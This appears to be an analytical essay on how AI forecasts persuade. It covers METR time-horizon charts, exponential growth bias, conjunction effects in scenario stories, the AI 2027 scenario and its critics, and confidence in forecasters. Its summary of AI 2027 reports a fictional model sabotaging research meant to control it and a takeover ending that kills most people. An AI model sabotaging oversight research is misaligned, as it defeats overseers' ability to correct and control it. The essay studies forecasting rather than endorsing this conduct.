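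*AI 2027* opens by predicting that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the industrial revolution had. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Guardian* in 2025 that AI would be ten times bigger than the industrial revolution and perhaps ten times faster.

The industrial revolution shows that technology can remake an economy, which supports the claim that AI could do the same, but not the claim that it will do so quickly. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that British output per head grew by only about half a per cent a year, or less, until 1830. Predictions of a larger change within ten years therefore need other evidence for that pace.

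The electrification analogy depends on how much firms must reorganise to use AI. Part of the delay David described came from buildings and machinery, which matter less for software that reaches offices over existing connections. Firms still have to redesign jobs, check the output and settle who is liable for mistakes. Unlike an electric motor, though, a sufficiently capable AI system might help with the reorganisation. Kapoor and colleagues answer this kind of objection with an example from medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They add that better institutions could shorten the trials. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the delay is work that AI could do and how much is waiting that it could not shorten.

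The Manhattan Project is a weaker guide to AI. Its physicists had theoretical grounds to expect that a bomb should work, and a successful test was unmistakable. AI companies have comparable resources, but they have no equivalent theory for predicting how much computing power it would take to automate office work, and people would dispute whether a given system had met that goal.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses past technologies as a scale for rating AI's likely impact by 2040. Experts on the panel gave, on average, a 35 per cent chance that AI would rank with electricity and another 35 per cent that it would rank with agriculture or higher. Together these give a 70 per cent chance of an impact at least as large as electricity's by 2040, only 18 years after ChatGPT's release. Most of the experts seem to accept electricity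 as a guide to how important AI will be, but not to how quickly its effects will arrive.

### Straight lines on a graph

Forecasters who expect rapid change usually support their predicted dates with a trend line. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second a thousand dollars had bought since 1900. He used a logarithmic scale, on which each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. He also marked his estimates of the computing power of insect, mouse and human brains. His curve reached the level of the human brain in the 2020s, and he predicted that a computer would pass for a person in conversation by 2029.

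Aschenbrenner's chart works similarly. It shows growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, and labels levels of it "preschooler", "smart high schooler" and "automated AI researcher". He wrote that expecting the last of these by 2027 "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph", but it also requires believing the labels. Kurzweil's and Aschenbrenner's lines both concern computing, and each author supplied the conversion into intelligence. A reader who finds the plotted data accurate may accept that conversion without noticing that it is a separate claim.

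METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures ability more directly. In Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, its researchers timed skilled people on tasks in software and AI research, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks lengthen, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Across those six years the horizon doubled about every 207 days.

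Growth in time horizons has since accelerated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

People now use METR's time-horizon chart as an argument in its own right. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who said many people first encounter the case that AI will matter greatly through METR's benchmark. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the *New York Times* compared the trend to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. They add that the chart encouraged campaigns by Senator Bernie Sanders and others to slow AI development.

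### How the forecaster's choices move the date

To extend such a trend, a forecaster needs the current horizon (h₀), a target (h₁) and the doubling time (D):

time remaining = D × log₂(h₁ / h₀)

Changing only the starting year of a trend line can move its forecast by 17 months. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes, about five doublings short of a month of work (167 hours). METR gave doubling times of 196 days for the trend from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. At those rates, the horizon would reach a month of work in July 2028, September 2027 and February 2027, respectively.

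The forecaster also has to decide how reliable the AI must be. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 per cent success were a quarter to a sixth as long as at 50 per cent. The next table starts from a 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 and assumes an 80 per cent horizon one-fifth as long.

| Target | Success rate | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
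| One month of work | 50 per cent | September 2027 | May 2028 |
| One month of work | 80 per cent | May 2028 | September 2029 |
| One year of work | 50 per cent | October 2028 | May 2030 |
| One year of work | 80 per cent | June 2029 | September 2031 |

A writer could publish any of these dates as the forecast from "the METR trend". If being able to do most office work means completing year-long tasks 80 per cent of the time, AI would reach that level by 2030 at the recent pace but not at the older one.

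Errors in measuring the current horizon matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. A plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A 2.3-fold error equals 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace.

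The shape of the curve can matter far more. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to METR's data up to November 2025. The S-curve fitted better than METR's exponential and put the turning point, after which growth would slow, in June 2025. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about two hours, so the curve implied a ceiling of roughly four hours. Within a month after the paper appeared, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

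Ge and colleagues said they were only showing that exponential forecasts were fragile, not offering a rigorous forecast. But their own S-curve was at least as fragile. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

Trends can also bend upward, in which case extending the earlier line underestimates progress. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, which was already above the long-run trend. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) later described a sharper bend in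 a different measure, OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict text from its own codebase. Since February 2026, prediction error had fallen about seven times faster than in the previous four years.

### From software tasks to office work

Even an accurate forecast of METR's horizons would not show how well AI will do office work. METR cautions that most of its tasks involve software, come with clear instructions and allow automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and less definite goals. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had accelerated on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily check answers and train models on them.

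METR's latest tests included tasks that require judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the evaluations the models designed to be useful. This agrees with Kapoor and colleagues' argument that the gap is widening between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones.

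The writer Ramez Naam makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared METR-style horizons, which he inferred from other benchmark scores, with AI companies' internal figures. At an 80 per cent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading models of September 2026, he put the inferred horizon at 26.7 hours and OpenAI's at about 12 minutes.

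The gap is smaller at 50 per cent success. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks, which suggests a 50 per cent horizon of two or three hours, compared with METR's 27 hours. Much of the remaining difference could come from whose working time is used to measure task length. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor 27 hours might take an insider between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect its own researchers' speed, the two figures are compatible.

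This does not explain why success falls so quickly between 50 and 80 per cent. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible as specified, and even a few of these would make 80 per cent hard to reach. Whatever the cause, an employer deciding whether to leave office work to AI needs high reliability, and a chart of 50 per cent horizons makes that reliability look closer than it is.

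Equal distances on the chart may not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result makes the straight line weaker evidence that underlying ability has improved steadily.

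### Misjudging exponential growth

People who extend exponential trends by intuition tend to underestimate growth, the opposite of an overconfident forecaster's mistake. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed participants exponentially growing numbers, such as a pollution index, and asked them to continue the series. Often two-thirds of them gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of growth processes improved their answers.

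METR's figures show how much a linear forecast can underestimate exponential growth. A time horizon of 27 hours that doubled every 3.6 months would reach about 27,600 hours in three years, or almost 14 years of work. Someone who instead added the most recent gain, 13.5 hours, every 3.6 months would expect 162 hours, or about one month of work.

Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, may make a rapid AI timeline sound absurd to people who have seen the same data as the forecaster. In experiments early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that correcting people's misunderstanding of how infections grow increased their support for social distancing. But the virus was known to spread exponentially at that stage. The dispute over AI is partly about whether exponential growth will continue, so showing that doubters are bad at extrapolation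 does not settle it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey shows how hard it is to tell bias from scepticism. In April and May 2026 the institute asked when AI would have an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among people with strong forecasting records, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The horizon was then 1.5 hours, and even at the old rate of one doubling every 207 days, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. Exponential growth bias could explain why all three medians were later, but so could a belief that progress would slow or, among the public, unfamiliarity with the benchmark.

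Readers can extend a straight line on a logarithmic chart with a ruler, but many find the scale hard to read. When Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed Americans a graph of Covid-19 deaths in 2020, about 84 per cent of those who saw an ordinary scale correctly answered a basic question about it, compared with 41 per cent of those who saw a logarithmic one. The logarithmic group also predicted the following week's deaths less accurately. The METR chart may therefore show readers that growth is steady but leave many unsure how fast it is.

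### Whether charts persuade by looking scientific

Critics sometimes suggest that trend charts persuade simply because they look scientific. The best-known evidence is Aner Tal and Brian Wansink's 2014 study *Blinded with Science*. About 60 people read a description of a new drug, and some also saw a simple bar chart that repeated the result in the text. Of those who saw the chart, 97 per cent believed the drug worked, compared with 68 per cent of those who read only the text. Tal and Wansink concluded that even trivial graphs lend a claim the authority of science.

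The computer scientists Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen could not reproduce this result in four replications with 623 participants in total. The text with the chart was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to help people understand how well the drug worked, but only slightly. The replications deserve more weight because their sample was about ten times as large as the original experiment's, and because Cornell University later found that Wansink had committed academic misconduct in his research.

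The bar chart in these experiments added nothing to the text, whereas a METR chart gives readers data that most of them have never seen and a trend line they can extend. If it changes minds, that is probably because of the data and the future the line suggests, which depends on how the line is drawn. In dprkay (2026), *dprkay's Shortform*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong redrew another METR graph, which tracked the abilities of Anthropic's models, with several trend lines and with none. METR had argued that a single jump in ability was not the whole explanation, but dprkay found that a jump followed by a moderately steeper slope also fitted the points well. An experiment that showed readers the same points with different lines would test the persuasive power of extrapolation more directly than the drug studies did.

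## Scenarios told as stories

A trend line can supply a date, but it doesn't show what the years before that date would be like in much detail. Some forecasters therefore write the future as a story, with named companies and events that each lead to the next. Every added event gives the forecast another way to be wrong, but readers often find the longer version easier to believe.

### The arithmetic of a detailed story

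The conjunction rule of probability theory states that two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A)

In one story about office AI, a claims handler in Leeds finds her queue empty one morning in March 2030. For this to happen, such AI must exist by then, and her employer must also have bought it, trusted it with claims and let it run overnight. The story is therefore less likely than the simple claim that such AI will exist by then.

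Now suppose a scenario has six steps. AI companies raise the money for larger data centres, their new models learn to do month-long tasks, the models speed up AI research, a rival country steals one of them, governments decline to intervene, and offices hand over their work. If each step has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

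A reader who finds every single step likely should still expect the story to fail about three times in four.

That figure is too low if the forecaster estimated each 80 per cent separately, without assuming the earlier steps, because the steps may share a cause. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each step has a 95 per cent chance if it is fast and a 65 per cent chance if it is slow. The average is still 80 per cent, but the chance of all six is

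½ × 0.95⁶ + ½ × 0.65⁶ ≈ 0.41

A stronger correlation would raise the result further, up to 80 per cent if the steps always occurred together.

These calculations give the probability of one route to an outcome, which can usually be reached by several. For example, offices could hand over their work even if no theft occurred. So a sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of a scenario's steps and concludes that its ending has only a 26 per cent chance is also making a mistake.

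### Why a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman, the psychologists who ran the disease experiment described earlier, showed in 1983 that people often break the conjunction rule. In their best-known problem, they described a woman called Linda in terms that suggested she was a feminist. Most participants then judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. When the researchers left out the description, almost everyone followed the rule.

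Other problems in the same paper are more like stories. The researchers told 115 students about a man chosen at random from a health survey, and 58 per cent thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the question instead combined the heart attack with the age of a second, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29 per cent. Extra detail was evidently more persuasive when it helped to explain the event. Similarly, students thought a suspect more likely to have killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than to have killed him at all, even though the latter includes killing him for any other reason, such as revenge or self-defence. The researchers found that adding a motive had this effect when the motive was believable but readers would not have thought of it themselves.

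In July 1982 they tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The table gives the average answers to this and two similar questions. (The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

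| Participants | Outcome | Outcome alone | Added cause | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Suspension of US–Soviet relations | 0.14% | Invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30 per cent fall in US oil consumption | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Students | Flood that drowns more than 1,000 people in North America | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

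Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred. That probability is high, and it raises their estimate of the chance that both will happen. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the lesson to his own field by inviting readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

However, each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others had overlooked, and they could reasonably have raised their estimate of a break by any route. The smaller effect for oil fits this reading because, as Tversky and Kahneman point out, a fall in consumption already brings a price rise to mind. A good scenario can therefore correct an oversight, but it misleads readers who then treat that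 one route as more likely than the outcome itself.

Other researchers have reproduced the Linda result many times, including with money at stake, though they disagree about how much of it comes from how people interpret the question. The result for professional forecasters comes from only two questions at a single conference.

The wording of the question also affects how often people make this error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had them, 65 per cent of participants gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked instead how many men out of 100 belonged to each group, the error rate fell to 25 per cent. A reader of an AI scenario could likewise picture 100 possible futures and ask how many contain the ending, and how many of those also contain the plot.

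### Imagining an event

A story also makes readers imagine its events, and imagining an event can make it seem likelier even without an added cause. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. The students were more likely to predict the victory they had imagined. Carroll attributed this to people judging an event's likelihood partly by how easily it comes to mind.

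Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter extended the result to people's own lives in 1982. Participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to think the event was more likely to happen to them. In a field experiment, the researchers described the benefits of cable television to some homeowners and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying those benefits. About 47 per cent of those who imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 20 per cent of those who only heard the description.

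Derek Koehler reviewed such studies in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed a different mechanism. To explain or imagine an event, people temporarily assume it is true and judge how well it fits what they know. They then find it hard to return to a neutral view of the evidence. If Koehler is right, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true should raise their confidence in it. Reading a scenario is such a task, because readers can't follow what happens next without accepting that a company has built a certain AI system.

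The basic effect has held up across many studies. Hirt and the psychologist Keith Markman surveyed the field a few years later and wrote that the results "consistently" went the same way. But most of these studies tested variations on the idea with modest numbers of students, and few were exact replications. The cable television result comes from one experiment.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Those who read about familiar, concrete symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, but those who struggled to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. Asking the public to picture something as abstract as superintelligence could therefore make it seem more remote, and a concrete plot may avoid this problem.

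Emotion seems to matter too. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, had 30 students imagine encounters with people they knew and rate the plausibility of each from 1 to 5. Students gave higher ratings to encounters they had imagined four times in a day than to those they had imagined once, but only when the events were emotional. The average rose from 2.27 to 2.77 for unpleasant events and from 2.47 to 2.81 for pleasant ones, with no reliable change for neutral ones. Without repetition, emotional events were rated less plausible than neutral ones, and repetition removed that difference. The experiment was small and concerned personal life, so it is only weak evidence about how repeated exposure to the same frightening AI story affects people.

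### Absorption, and stories compared with facts

Whereas participants in the imagination experiments were instructed to imagine, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied the effects of imagining prompted by a story. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), they defined "transportation" as absorption in a story, a state that combines attention, feeling and mental images, and devised a questionnaire to measure it. Participants read a story in which a psychiatric patient murders a little girl at a shopping centre. The more absorbed they were, the more their beliefs agreed with the story, and the fewer false notes they found when asked to mark any. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

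People who are easily absorbed may already hold different beliefs from others, so this correlation alone is weak evidence that absorption changes beliefs. In their fourth experiment, with 258 participants, Green and Brock therefore gave some readers instructions that made absorption harder, and the story influenced those readers' beliefs less. A 2016 meta-analysis by Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard supports the general finding that stories influence beliefs. It combined 37 tests and found an average correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about a third of a standard deviation. That is roughly three times the average effect of metaphorical framing that Brugman and colleagues found. But most of the 37 tests compared people who had been given a story with people who had not, so the effect could come from the story's content as well as its form.

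In *The narrative of policy change*, Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023) compared a story with plain information in an online experiment with about 6,000 people. Learning about the Inflation Reduction Act, an American climate law, strengthened people's belief that government responds to citizens by only 0.07 standard deviations. Watching a short fictional film about campaigners, presented as a loose backstory to the law, strengthened that belief by 0.5 standard deviations. The film also raised donations to lobbying organisations by 19 per cent, while the information had no effect on climate advocacy. However, the two differed in what they claimed as well as in format, because the film showed citizens succeeding and the information described a law.

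*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports one such experiment, on state legislators and AI policy. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email webinar invitations to more than 7,300 American state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office to one of six versions. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and control emails only described the think tank. Each of these three types had one version with an economic emphasis and one with an ethical emphasis.

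Compared with the control version, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 128 would have responded to the information and 134 to the story. The economic and ethical versions did equally well. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI responded more to both stories and information.

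Schiff and Schiff describe the stories in their summary as just as "persuasive" as expert information, but they measured whether offices clicked on links and signed up for or attended the webinar. An official can click on a story without believing it. The stories also concerned current events, which a reader could check. The experiment shows that a story can draw an office's attention to AI as well as a fact sheet can, but not whether a story about 2030 would change what anyone there expects.

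### The case of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely discussed AI scenario of recent years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a shorter scenario in 2021 and founded the AI Futures Project to produce a sequel. The team published it on its own website on 3 April 2025.

The story begins in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants that can order a burrito. The early chapters each cover several months, and those from January 2027 onward cover one month each. An American company called OpenBrain builds a series of models, Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, and uses each to speed up the research behind the next. The authors invented the company to avoid singling out a real one, and gave it a Chinese rival called DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2. Later that year, OpenBrain staff find signs that a newer model is sabotaging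 research meant to keep it under control. Someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down.

At that point the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and in 2030 AI systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company adopts safer methods and its AI stays loyal, though a small group of people may hold a lot of power. As readers scroll, a panel beside the text updates figures such as OpenBrain's revenue. Separate research supplements explain the authors' forecasts of AI timelines, the speed of later progress, computing power, security and AI systems' goals.

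*AI 2027* complains that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague". Its authors say they chose to be concrete even though this meant describing only one of many possible futures, and they knew that so much detail would make the story less likely to come true. They argue that writing out the whole picture makes forecasters notice questions they would otherwise miss, and that specific predictions let others judge years later who was right. They compare the exercise to the American military's war games about Taiwan.

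They also wanted to reach people. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo calls this kind of forecasting an "elegant, convenient way to communicate your view to other people". Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the team's drafts to make them more engaging. In *Introducing AI 2027*, he hoped the scenario would either make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible" or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed. A vivid story could make the timeline feel plausible even if readers never examined its assumptions, but they would have to examine them to explain their disagreement. Alexander also described it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning it moves faster than most futures the team thought possible. The team's most likely year for AGI was 2027, but their medians were later.

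Eli Lifland, another co-author of *AI 2027*, looked back on the project in August 2026 in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. Lifland said the team aimed to be as plausible as possible at its chosen level of detail. For the main points, such as whether the AI would turn against its makers, the team tried to choose what it thought most likely, then filled in details it knew were improbable. Lifland thought there was perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance that the AI would have the particular goals the story gives it.

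Choosing the likeliest event at every step would not have solved the problem. Lifland's example was an extraordinary event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likelier option will leave it out every time, yet over three years the chance of at least one such event is

1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 0.67

A scenario with no surprises can be less realistic than one with a few, even though each particular surprise is unlikely. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few surprises, but added that more would have been easy for critics to attack.

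Lifland also openly acknowledged that a scenario can persuade because it "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and people are more likely to read it to the end. Research on imagination and absorption would predict this, but Lifland was reporting an impression of readers, not a measurement.

### The model behind the story

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the timelines supplement to *AI 2027*. titotal did not object to speculative stories about AI, but thought that *AI 2027* had spread so widely because it paired a compelling story with research that looked rigorous, and that the research was too weak to support the story.

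The supplement forecast when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do all the coding work of a company's best engineer, only much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended METR's time horizons, and gave a weight of about 45 per cent to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time needed for every future doubling put together is

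4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. Even if the AI of 2025 could have managed only tasks of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the curve would still have passed any target before the end of the decade. titotal found little argument in the supplement for choosing this curve, and showed that the model, run backwards, also matched past progress badly. Other curves fitted METR's data about as well, and their forecasts for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

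The authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and replied in full in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They admitted "a few outright errors" and blamed a bug for much of the model's poor match with past data. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few the authors found themselves, moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 under Lifland's assumptions. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30. The authors agreed that many different lines fit the data, but replied that people have to make decisions about AI anyway, and that intuition supported by an imperfect model is better than intuition alone.

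They defended the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI system that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. They also expect the planning skills that AI needs for one very long task to carry over to even longer ones. The first argument supports acceleration at some stage, but it does not show that the acceleration had begun by 2025 or that 10 per cent was the right rate. The size of the correction supports titotal's view that the original calculation was fragile. A 30 per cent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would still have justified a warning.

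The dispute also raised the question of how far the story had rested on the model. Lifland told AXRP that the team had put its computing forecasts straight into the scenario, but had done the timelines forecast later, mainly to explain its reasoning. Moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. The story was therefore originally based on the authors' judgement, and the faults in the model undermined only the apparent support of a separate calculation. A reader who assumed that the authors had built the model first and then dramatised its results would have given the date too much credit.

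### Informing and persuading

Tversky and Kahneman accepted that a scenario can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability. They objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, partly because it is easy to narrate a plan succeeding through a series of likely steps, while the same plan can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely.

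Writing a scenario can teach its own authors something. Lifland's team tried for some time to write a hopeful ending that would still work if making advanced AI safe took more than a few months, but they could not make the international politics believable. The failed attempt showed them which assumption their optimism depended on. They would not have discovered this by saying in general terms that governments should cooperate.

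Readers benefit from being able to find an assumption and change it, and *AI 2027* helps them somewhat. At the end of its 2026 section, an expandable box explains that the forecast is much less grounded from there on, and that the events of 2027 could unfold up to about five times more slowly or more quickly. At the slowest pace, they would last until the early 2030s. The story itself continues in the present tense, month by month, so a reader who doesn't open the box will see no change in how sure the authors are.

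An alternative story may help more than a warning. Hirt and Markman found that people who explained two possible outcomes of an event showed less of the usual bias than people who explained one. Lifland gave a similar reason for the two endings of AI 2027, saying that a single one might have made the authors look more confident than they were. But both endings follow from the same events, and in both, superintelligence arrives within about a year of AI learning to code. Comparing them may make a reader less certain of catastrophe, but it doesn't help the reader imagine AI progress slowing down.

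To get more variety, the authors offered prizes for rival scenarios. They recommended one entry, titotal's *Slopworld*, to their readers, although titotal does not present it as a forecast. Detail makes a story about disappointing AI more convincing, just as it does a story about superintelligence, so a sceptic who is convinced by such a story should multiply the probabilities of its steps too. Lifland told AXRP that the contest entries were less exciting than the team had hoped and that more readers than expected had focused on the year in the title. He thought the most useful objections were to the timelines model, for which the authors had published numbers and code that a critic could run.

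## Confident claims, dates and probabilities

The year in the title of *AI 2027* made its writers sound surer about timing than they were. Other forecasters sound sure on purpose because they expect audiences to prefer it. Experiments on advice partly support that expectation. People tend to think a confident speaker knows more, at least until they find out the speaker was wrong, and they have little chance of finding that out before the late 2030s if the forecast is about those years.

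### When confidence is evidence

The confidence heuristic is the tendency to take a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge or accuracy. It is often reasonable, since people who know a subject usually speak more firmly than people who are guessing. A listener can learn less from a firm tone when people who are guessing often use it too.

Suppose half of the people who make public forecasts about AI know the subject well, and 80 per cent of those speak confidently. If only 20 per cent of the others do, the chance that a confident speaker knows the subject is

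(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If the others speak confidently just as often as the experts, the chance falls to 0.5, and the tone tells the listener nothing.

People who are guessing have a reason to hold back only if bluffing can cost them something. A speaker who cares only about influence will bluff when

G > p × L

where G is the influence gained by sounding sure, p is the chance that the audience discovers the bluff, and L is the influence lost if it does. Confidence is therefore good evidence of knowledge where mistakes come to light and listeners remember them, and poor evidence elsewhere.

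### The overconfident stock adviser

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, gave the heuristic its name. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. The advisers always agreed on the direction, and both were right about 18 stocks out of 24. But one exaggerated by 15 percentage points, saying 80 per cent, for example, when his well-calibrated rival said 65. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), two-thirds of the students preferred to hire the one who exaggerated. They thought he knew more, and in the third experiment they also tended to credit him with more correct predictions.

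The students saw how each stock performed, so they could in principle have caught him. A little arithmetic shows why that was hard. Take a stock that really has a 65 per cent chance of rising. When it rises, which is most of the time, the adviser who said 80 looks closer to the truth. He does much worse when it falls, but only an average over many stocks brings this out. If each forecast's penalty is the square of its distance from the outcome (1 for a rise, 0 for a fall), the average penalties are

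- for 65 per cent: 0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35 × 0.65² ≈ 0.23
- for 80 per cent: 0.65 × 0.20² + 0.35 × 0.80² = 0.25

Few people would notice such a small difference over 24 stocks without keeping score. The students may therefore have preferred the extreme adviser because he seemed more accurate on most days, not just because he sounded sure. Price and Stone acknowledged a related possibility, that his judgements were easier to tell apart.

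### When the mistake comes out

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues showed that a blatant error can make a confident witness less credible than an unsure one who makes the same error. As Jarrett (2007) recounts in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students each read one of four versions of an invented court transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either certain or unsure, and in half of the versions got a time wrong by an hour and a half. Students found the certain witness more credible than the unsure one when there was no error, but less credible when there was. Each group had only about a dozen students, but a second experiment, in which 103 people judged two witnesses to a car accident, found the same reversal.

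In later work, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argued that people assume a speaker's confidence is a valid guide until they have evidence of the speaker's calibration, meaning how well stated confidence matches accuracy. On this account, listeners trust confident forecasters at first and stop trusting them if the forecasts fail.

In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney, Meikle and colleagues asked 444 people online to choose a partner for a quiz with a cash prize. One candidate was confident about a practice round and the other was cautious. Some participants read the candidates' statements, such as "I'm confident that I did excellent". Others watched videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds. In these, the confident candidate leaned back with his arms spread over the neighbouring chairs, while the cautious one hunched and spoke softly. At first, 68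 per cent of the readers and 69 per cent of the viewers chose the confident man.

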